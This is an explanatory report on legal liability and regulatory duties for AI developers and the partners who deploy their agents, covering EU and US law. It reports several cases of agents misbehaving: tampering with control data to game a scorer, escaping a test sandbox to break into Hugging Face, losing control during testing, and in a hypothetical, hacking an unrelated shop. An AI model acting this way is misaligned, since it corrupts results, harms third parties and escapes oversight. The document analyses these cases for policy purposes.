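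The volunteer has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other products used with it, and any ability it has to keep learning. Unlike under the American intermediary rule, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. The European Parliament and Council also state in the preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. But a later model that cheats less doesn't in itself prove that an earlier one was defective.

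#### Evidence and proof

The volunteer probably has no access to the agent's logs. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. The presumption could help her if the raw readings are gone but the evidence still makes tampering a likely cause. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

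The developer's most promising defence is that the defect lies in the design of the finished product, not in the component it supplied. It would argue that the scorer and the editable controls made the drug company's workflow unsafe. The developer has to prove this, and evidence from other partners could be decisive. The defence would be weak if the same model had discarded controls in ten differently designed workflows, but much stronger if it had done so only in this one.

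The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the developer knew, so it is unlikely to work for a tendency that researchers have already documented. Individual countries may restrict or remove it. A developer whose update to a hosted model caused the defect can't escape liability by showing that the model was safe when the partner first connected to it.

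#### Who pays, and for what

If the developer and the drug company are both liable, the volunteer can collect the full amount from either one. If her damages are €4 million and the developer's share is 30%, she can collect all €4 million from the developer, which can then try to recover €2.8 million from the drug company. If the drug company is bankrupt, the developer bears that loss. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the volunteer would receive only €1.2 million from the developer. An indemnity between the two companies may affect who finally pays, but under the directive it can't reduce what they owe her.

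However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm. The table shows how the directive's rules would apply to examples from the earlier sections, ignoring when and where each one happened.

| Harm | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| The volunteer's liver damage | Yes |
| The drug company's wasted experiments | No, because only individuals have a right to compensation |
| Hugging Face's costs after the break-in | No, for the same reason |
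| Personal information that an agent read | No, though data-protection law may provide a claim |
| Private files that an agent destroyed | Yes, if the owner didn't use them for work and can't restore them for free |

The directive will therefore be much more useful to victims in biology than in cybersecurity. It is also a poor fit for tests of unreleased models, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt too, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

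#### When the new rules apply

The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the directive's cutoff from 9 to 8 December 2026, so it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. A model first supplied in November 2026 remains under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes the model and its risks can count as a new product.

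Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. An individual generally can't sue a private company directly under an EU directive, so if a country is late, the volunteer would have to rely on the national law already in force. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Germany's progress shows how tight the timetable was. In January the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, commented on the burden for manufacturers, especially component makers. The government's bill (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) had its first reading on 4 March, and A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives 9 December as the planned start date. In April the medical-technology association BVMed (2026) expected parliament to finish by the end of May. Its presentation confirms that the old law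 will still cover products marketed up to and including 8 December.

#### The proposal that the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made negligence easier to prove, and it covered businesses as well as individuals, so it might have helped a company that an AI agent had hacked. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies are involved.

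The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants them to cover testing and development, which would address the problem of unreleased models. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims, so the Act can't replace a right to damages.

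### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

Most American legal activity in 2026 concerns what developers did with their own models. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of concealing serious risks while promoting ChatGPT. The suit includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The suit may help clarify how tort law applies to AI, but it concerns a product that OpenAI sells directly to the public.

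In August, a group of other states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack until it could show that it had them under control. Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes an investigation under consumer protection law, which covers unfair or deceptive business conduct. The investigation isn't a claim for Hugging Face's losses.

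California announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

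Blycha and colleagues cite this case as a test of whether AI providers' safeguards are adequate. It may become one, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but the tugboat case shows that a common practice can still be careless.

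California's claims also differ from the volunteer's. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted each person it found OpenAI had misled.

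The case could still matter to injured people, because evidence that comes out in court might help private claimants show what OpenAI knew. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI laboratories should be liable for what they build and opposed exempting them. Law360's later article *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators for civil and criminal liability. The senators' September proposals are the most relevant to partnerships because they would apply to the users of advanced models as well as the makers. Because they are only proposals, an injured person can't sue under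 them.

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, Kovacs (2026) reported on September 30 in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. According to Stanciuc, Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

An employment case is closer to the relationship between a developer and its partner. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The claim arose under discrimination law, and the court did not decide whether Workday was liable. But the ruling suggests that a supplier can face a claim of its own when its software does a job that its customer would otherwise do.

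### Should liability be strict?

The best argument for strict liability concerns accidents that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose a deployment earns the developer and partner $30,000 a year in combined profit. Even after they take every worthwhile precaution, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 million injury to outsiders, so the expected harm is $50,000 a year. The companies owe nothing for that harm under negligence law, so they will continue the deployment even though it costs society more than it earns. Strict liability would make them pay for the harm, so they would probably stop.

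Under strict liability, victims also do not have to prove what went wrong inside a developer's training process. Someone is still liable when both companies were careful, so the volunteer would be compensated without having to show that anyone was at fault.

The incidents of 2026 support strict liability less than they might seem to. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, describes the recent hacks as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. If so, negligence law could already deal with them, as long as victims can get the evidence and courts will compensate their kind of loss. The American rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, is harder to apply for the same reason. It imposes strict liability when an uncommon activity remains highly dangerous even if everyone takes reasonable care, but a properly sealed network would probably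 have prevented the break-ins at Irregular.

Another objection, made by Blycha and colleagues, is that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A developer facing unlimited claims might drop small biology companies first, because they are the least able to share the cost, even though some may be doing valuable research. Partners would also have less reason to maintain their controls if the developer had to pay for every failure. Letting the developer recover money from a careless partner would reduce that problem, but only if the partner could pay.

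Liability law for nuclear power offers a compromise. In the United States, as Kierans and colleagues explain, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for radiation damage. The cap is meant to get victims paid quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage itself. Nuclear operators are also liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's security was inadequate. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose inadequate security let someone steal a dangerous model would be liable for the harm the thief caused with it.

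Strict liability makes the most sense when a developer supplies a model without its normal safeguards for work that could injure many strangers. The developer knows who the partner is, has chosen to take a greater risk, and can include the cost in its price. The argument is weaker for an ordinary office product built on a general-purpose model, because the developer knows little about the use and the partner can usually prevent the harm more cheaply.

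### Insurance for AI-enabled biology

Strict liability helps victims only if someone has the money to pay. A biology start-up worth $20 million could pay at most 0.04% of the damage from a $50 billion outbreak. The threat of a judgment above $20 million wouldn't make the start-up more careful, since it can't lose more than it has.

Insurance could provide more money, and insurers can require safer practices or charge careless customers more. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives several reasons why biology is difficult to insure. Contamination that closes a laboratory for a week is a limited loss, whereas an infection that escapes can keep spreading without any further mistake. It may cross borders, and some losses may appear much later with no clear cause. Insurers and courts would then have to work out which country's law applies and which policy pays. The developer, the researcher and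 the laboratory may each have a different insurer, and each insurer may say another should pay.

No standard insurance policy seems to cover this combination of risks, though existing policies cover parts of it. Clinical trials in the EU, for example, must have insurance or a similar arrangement to compensate injured participants, so the volunteer might receive money without suing the developer. A laboratory's general liability policy may cover an ordinary accident, but many insurers added exclusions for communicable diseases after Covid-19, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026. A laboratory with both exclusions could have no cover for an outbreak that began with an agent's mistake.

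Even a policy without those exclusions would cover only a small part of the worst case. Suppose a partner buys $100 million of cover and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the $50 billion outbreak. The policy would pay for 0.2% of the damage. The insurer's expected payout for that risk would be $10,000 a year, enough to fund only a few laboratory inspections. Private insurance is therefore much better suited to injuries like the volunteer's than to an outbreak, for which governments would probably have to provide most of the compensation.

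## Statutory duties of model developers

AI-specific laws require developers to document and test their models before any injury happens, whereas lawsuits and insurance deal with injuries afterward. These laws also require developers to report certain accidents to the authorities. Regulators can enforce these duties even when nobody has a claim for damages.

Under the EU AI Act, whoever develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market is the model's "provider" and has duties for it. A partner that builds the model into a product, or into a tool for its own staff, is usually the provider of an "AI system" and may have separate duties for that system.

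The EU AI Act covers models even when access to them is gated. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), a developer puts a model on the EU market when it first offers the model there through an online interface or copies it onto a customer's servers. A developer that supplies a model only outside the EU can stay outside the Act by clearly ruling out the model's use in the EU. If a partner still sells a product containing the model in the EU, the partner counts as the provider of both the product and the model.

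### What developers must tell their partners

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every general-purpose model. It requires the developer to prepare two sets of documents (European Commission, *Article 53*, online edition of the text in force on 27 July 2026). The first describes how the developer trained and tested the model, and regulators can ask to see it. The second is for companies that want to build on the model. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

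The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the partner's documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, instructions for integrating it, and information about its training data. The list doesn't include known failure modes. In the drug screen, the developer could complete every item without mentioning that its agents discard control samples. This omission would arguably still breach the general requirement to give the partner a good understanding of the model's limitations, but that requirement is harder to enforce than a listed item.

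Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence don't have to prepare either set, unless the model is advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" (explained below).

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A partner can also report a developer through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The process is confidential but not anonymous, so a start-up that depends on one developer may hesitate to use it. The channel is open only to companies that build on models, so someone like the injured volunteer cannot use it.

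The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) defines the duty to partners more precisely. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to publish a contact point for partners, update the documentation when the model changes, and keep old versions for ten years. If a partner needs more information to understand the model's limitations, a signatory must provide it within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, though it can protect trade secrets.

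If the drug company had asked whether the model was known to tamper with the data used to calculate its own score, a signatory would have had two weeks to answer, but the company would have needed to know what to ask.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission expects the developer to explain how it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information.

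### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

In the Commission's view, a developer's safeguards manage risk but don't show that it is absent, so they don't take a model out of the systemic-risk category. A developer that offers a dangerous biology model only to vetted companies still has to meet Article 55.

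As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

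Because the systemic risk assessment covers how a model is used, the developer has to consider what could go wrong at its partners. A model that tends to corrupt safety data at hundreds of companies might pose a systemic risk, though a single botched drug screen would not.

A single botched screening could still be a serious incident. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" helps cover workflow-level failures, in which an agent's output often passes through other software or people before it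 hurts anyone.

The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" concerns AI systems, which partners often run. Article 55 requires the model's developer to report these incidents but doesn't require the partner to tell the developer what happened.

Developers may also worry that a serious incident report will count against them in court. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Commission has published a template for these reports and doesn't treat filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing. An injured person's lawyer may still want to read the report, however.

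The Code has a separate chapter for these models. Signatories agree to monitor a model after release as part of analysing its risks, and to maintain safety measures throughout its life. They must also devote resources to handling incidents, in proportion to how severe each incident is and how far their model was involved. A developer could therefore devote fewer resources to an accident like the hospital's deleted appointments, where the choice of model made little difference.

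### "High-risk" as a legal category

The Act's definition of "high-risk" covers only two groups of AI systems. It is narrower than the everyday meaning, which most people would apply to an agent that designs experiments on pathogens.

One group of high-risk AI systems consists of products, and safety components of products, that come under certain EU safety laws and need an independent assessment before sale, such as some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out this rule and refers to a list of uses that make up the other group. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A listed use does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural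 task, unless the system profiles people.

The list includes software that ranks job applicants and systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. It doesn't include drug discovery, security testing, or the hospital's appointment agent.

The closest entry for a security firm is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in services such as water and electricity. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes systems intended only for cybersecurity from that entry. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, notes that the draft treats linked agents as high-risk if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. A partner therefore couldn't avoid the label by splitting a listed job among several agents. The guidelines aren't binding, but a third law firm, Addleshaw Goddard,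 expects national authorities to follow them.

The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. Adding drug discovery would probably take new legislation.

The Act addresses dangers in biology and cybersecurity mainly through Article 55, which applies at the level of the model. This is a reasonable way to regulate dangerous capabilities, which come largely from training, but it works poorly for failures in a partner's workflow because the partner's system usually falls outside the high-risk rules.

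Those rules aren't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply to stand-alone systems, such as the job-applicant software, from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### The exemption for scientific research

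The Act doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption doesn't distinguish between universities and companies, so a drug company's in-house screening agent may well qualify.

The general-purpose model inside that agent doesn't qualify, because the developer also sells it to banks and call centres. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a harder case because it has life-sciences training and access to it is restricted. But it is a version of a general model, and if a customer used it to plan factory production, that would undermine any claim that research was its sole purpose. The exemption therefore helps partners much more than developers.

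The Act also excludes testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Irregular's work on an unreleased model would normally be excluded. Lawyers could argue over whether a test meant to be sealed became a real-world test when the model reached a real company. Elsewhere, the Act describes real-world testing as having a written plan, which suggests that its drafters had deliberate field trials in mind.

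### When a partner becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the Omnibus amendments, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

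The original provider then ceases to be the provider of the changed system, but it must help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. The drug company needed this information.

The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a developer that really doesn't want such uses, but a developer could also put the same sentence in every customer's terms and still take money for high-risk uses.

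The duty also falls on companies that supplied a whole AI system. A different paragraph covers developers that supplied only a model. It requires the developer and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The opt-out doesn't apply to that paragraph. The exception for free and open-source suppliers doesn't cover general-purpose models, which is strange, because a developer of open weights may not know who has downloaded them.

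But Article 25 applies only to systems on the high-risk list, so the Act's most explicit duty to disclose failure modes doesn't cover most drug research or security testing.

### A third of the original compute

A partner can also become the provider of a model by retraining it. The Act doesn't specify how much retraining this takes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the partner becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats retraining that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original as an indicator of such a change.

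Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which puts the threshold at 10²⁶. A drug company that fine-tunes the model on its laboratory results might use 10²² operations, and would need 10,000 times as many to reach the threshold. The Commission currently expects few modifications to cross it.

If the partner doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Oddly, a partner that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations would exceed the threshold if the developer had kept its figure secret, but would be far below it if the developer had disclosed the 3 × 10²⁶.

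A partner that modifies a model enough to become the provider of the modified version only has to document its own changes under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. But if the original model had systemic risk, the partner must meet Article 55 for the modified model and notify the Commission.

The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That is sound, but small modifications can be unpredictable too. A company that uses a tiny fraction of the original compute to fine-tune a model against exploitable tests may teach it to cheat. That company would almost never become the provider, even though it caused the change and the developer may know nothing about it.

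The Commission has some room to deal with such cases because the one-third figure is only an indicator. Its guidelines aren't binding either, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision. Who controls the weights also matters. If the partner fine-tunes the model through the developer's own interface, the developer keeps the weights, so it may count as the one modifying the model.

### California and New York

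The two American laws are narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A partner that only fine-tunes someone else's model would normally be neither, because it hasn't used that much computing power itself.

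All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer or user loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

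A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or similar crime, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. In a workflow-level failure the model usually does, so a developer couldn't rely on this exception just because the partner's software was also involved.

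New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that the act's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's and that the Trump administration would prefer one federal law to a patchwork of state laws.

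| | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | Usually above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Injury to one person | Report if serious | Report if it results from loss of control or a breach of the weights | Same as California |
| Property damage alone | Report if serious | Report if a catastrophic risk becomes real (over $1 billion) | Same as California |
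| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Both American deadlines depend on what the developer knows. Neither law requires the partner to report incidents, although any member of the public may. If a security firm does not tell the developer about an accident, the developer's 15-day or 72-hour reporting period may never start. Even a developer with its own records can be slow to find out, as when Anthropic discovered a January intrusion only in August.

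When New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her memorandum would have let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated company had modified the model. The memorandum appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act, don't include that language, but they do allow developers to file an amended report when they learn more. A large developer can still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

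New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalties section mentions only large ones. The act gives injured people no right to sue.

Both laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This requirement could matter more to partners than the rules on incidents. New York can fine a developer that commits in its framework to vetting every biology customer but lets some in unchecked, even if no accident follows. Because the developer chooses what to promise, a vague framework carries less legal risk for it than a specific one.

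### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

California's AI law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reports that OpenAI still had no duty to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

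The point about harm is largely right. Nobody was injured, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The statute does not exempt evaluations in general from incident reporting. Its exception for evaluations appears only in the category on deceiving the developer, and it covers only tests designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so the exception does not cover it. The law also leaves evaluation out of its definition of "deploy", but that definition affects when a developer must publish a report about a new model, not when it must report an incident. California's incident form must record whether the model was in internal use, which would make little sense if internal tests were exempt. If the agents had shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report it even though it was running a test.

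The deception category might have applied to the real attack. According to the outside investigators, the agents broke into Hugging Face partly to get around a check they believed the scorer would make. The state would have to show that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because OpenAI apparently never built the check, that argument is weak, though not hopeless.

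Mandatory reporting wouldn't have informed the public sooner. OpenAI announced the attack two days after it noticed suspicious activity, whereas the law would have allowed 15 days and kept the report confidential. A broader duty would be more useful for incidents that a company prefers not to announce. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but thinks more work remains.

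### Two failures and the duties they trigger

Two hypothetical accidents happen in February 2027, when New York's law will be in force. In both, a large developer that has signed the Code supplies a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which it offers in the EU, California and New York.

The biology case is the drug screen that led to the volunteer's liver damage in a European trial. In the cybersecurity case, a security firm with gated access gives its agent the wrong network permissions. The agent breaks into an unrelated online shop and copies the personal records of 400 European customers. The shop spends $2 million on the clean-up.

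| Developer's duty | Drug screen | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Give the partner documentation (Article 53) | Yes, before the accident | Yes, before the accident |
| Answer the partner's questions within 14 days (the Code) | Yes, if it asks | Yes, if it asks |
| Disclose failure modes or agree on help in writing (Article 25) | No, because the system isn't high-risk | No, for the same reason |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Yes, throughout | Yes, throughout |
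| Report a serious incident to the AI Office (Article 55) | Probably | Probably |
| Report to California within 15 days | Only if this was a loss of control | No |
| Report to New York within 72 hours | Only if this was a loss of control | No |

The volunteer's injury is clearly serious harm to health. The developer might argue that the screening agent was a research tool and that the Act exempts such tools and their output. A regulator could answer that the developer's duty to report arises from the general-purpose model, which isn't exempt. The regulator seems to have the better argument, but the Act's wording leaves room for dispute.

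Neither American law defines "loss of control". The agent in the drug screen edited files the company had let it edit, so most people would call this poor controls rather than a loss of control. The case for reporting would be stronger if the agent had broken into a locked folder to reach the readings.

In the security test, whether the developer must report the incident in Europe depends on what the agent copied. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so taking 400 people's records may breach obligations that protect it. If the agent had copied only the shop's source code, the developer would have to decide whether this was serious harm to property, which is much less clear. In the United States, the shop's $2 million loss is one five-hundredth of the catastrophic threshold, and nobody was hurt. The developer could therefore lawfully decline to report the incident to either state,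 even if the same model had broken into a dozen other shops that month.

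## Conditions of access and contracts with partners

A contract can fill some of the gaps in these laws. Neither California nor New York requires the security firm to tell the developer about the break-in, but the developer can make this a condition of access. A developer has most reason to set such conditions when it relaxes a model's safeguards for a partner it has vetted. Relaxing safeguards may also increase the developer's responsibility, since it has deliberately supplied a riskier model to a customer it knows. The developer may argue that the partner took over that responsibility by passing the vetting and signing the terms.

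### GPT-Rosalind's conditions

For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its June 2026 biology model, OpenAI relies mainly on vetting applicants, whereas its mass-market models also have stricter refusals and real-time blocking. Applicants must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses it. OpenAI also checks that private applicants are real businesses. *Request access*, the application page, adds that the organisation needs a process for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person accountable for safety.

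Once approved, the customer must limit the model to staff who need it, give them no more access than their work requires, and remove that access when they no longer need it. OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorised access and use that doesn't match the approved purpose. It also tries to notice when a customer leaves a security problem unfixed or starts using the model for something else. OpenAI can respond by requiring the customer to fix the problem or by narrowing or revoking access, but it has set no public thresholds, so a customer can't tell in advance which problems would lead OpenAI to revoke its access.

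The drug company that scored its agent on cleared compounds would probably meet the published conditions for access, because it does real research, can secure its accounts, and can name a safety officer. But none of those conditions covers how a customer scores its agent, whether the agent can edit the control readings, or whether anyone keeps the raw data. A reviewer who thought of these questions could ask them under the heading of governance.

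OpenAI has since widened access. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), the model left research preview on 11 September and became available to eligible organisations worldwide. Academic laboratories gained access in October. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) introduced a successor on 30 October.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for security work began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product line called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what vetting changes. In one, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused a user's request for a working attack on a published software flaw, but for a vetted user it wrote the attack and a practice server to try it on.

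The next request was to run the attack against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialised work, built a tool to do it and tested the tool on the practice server. The published request doesn't show who owned the address. OpenAI relies on the customer to have permission, so a mistyped address could send a real attack to a stranger.

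OpenAI's current help page for Daybreak describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and it is the only level at which OpenAI's newest general models refuse less. The reduced refusals stay off until the customer turns them on. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval, and requests to it must come from approved internet addresses. Checking the address helps OpenAI confirm who is using the model, but it doesn't control which systems the model attacks.

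Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell it, build it into a product or let their own customers use it. A purchase doesn't guarantee approval, and the customer is responsible for staying within the approved scope. These rules prevent other companies from coming between OpenAI and the user, so OpenAI at least knows which company is running the agent.

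A security firm that wants to serve clients has to apply to a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI's engineers help it build and validate the service. The programme calls for tightly bounded workflows, monitoring and human review, which should protect outsiders better than a promise of good conduct. The engineers' help also increases OpenAI's legal risk, because a court could treat it as substantial participation under the American rule for component suppliers.

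The contract terms for Trusted Access for Cyber require a customer to notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised access or use of the programme for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. But the firm whose agent broke into the online shop had authorised staff and an approved purpose, and its mistake was in the network permissions, so it could argue that the notification clause didn't require it to report anything. A clause that required notice whenever an agent touched a system outside its target would be harder to avoid.

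### Project Glasswing and open weights

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a then-unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. It began with about 50 partners, including Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Each new organisation has to meet Anthropic's requirements.

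The first partners' agreements included confidentiality protections. According to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), the partners asked for these because they were sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings, best practices, tools and code outside the programme. They may share them with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms. These norms usually give software maintainers time to fix a flaw before the details become public.

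This change helps third parties, since the same flaw often exists in many companies' software. It could also help with workflow-level failures. If one partner learns that its agent leaves the target network when a task is impossible, the other 200 or so partners would benefit from knowing. But partners share at their own discretion, and a company may be willing to publish a flaw it found in someone else's software but not an accident it caused.

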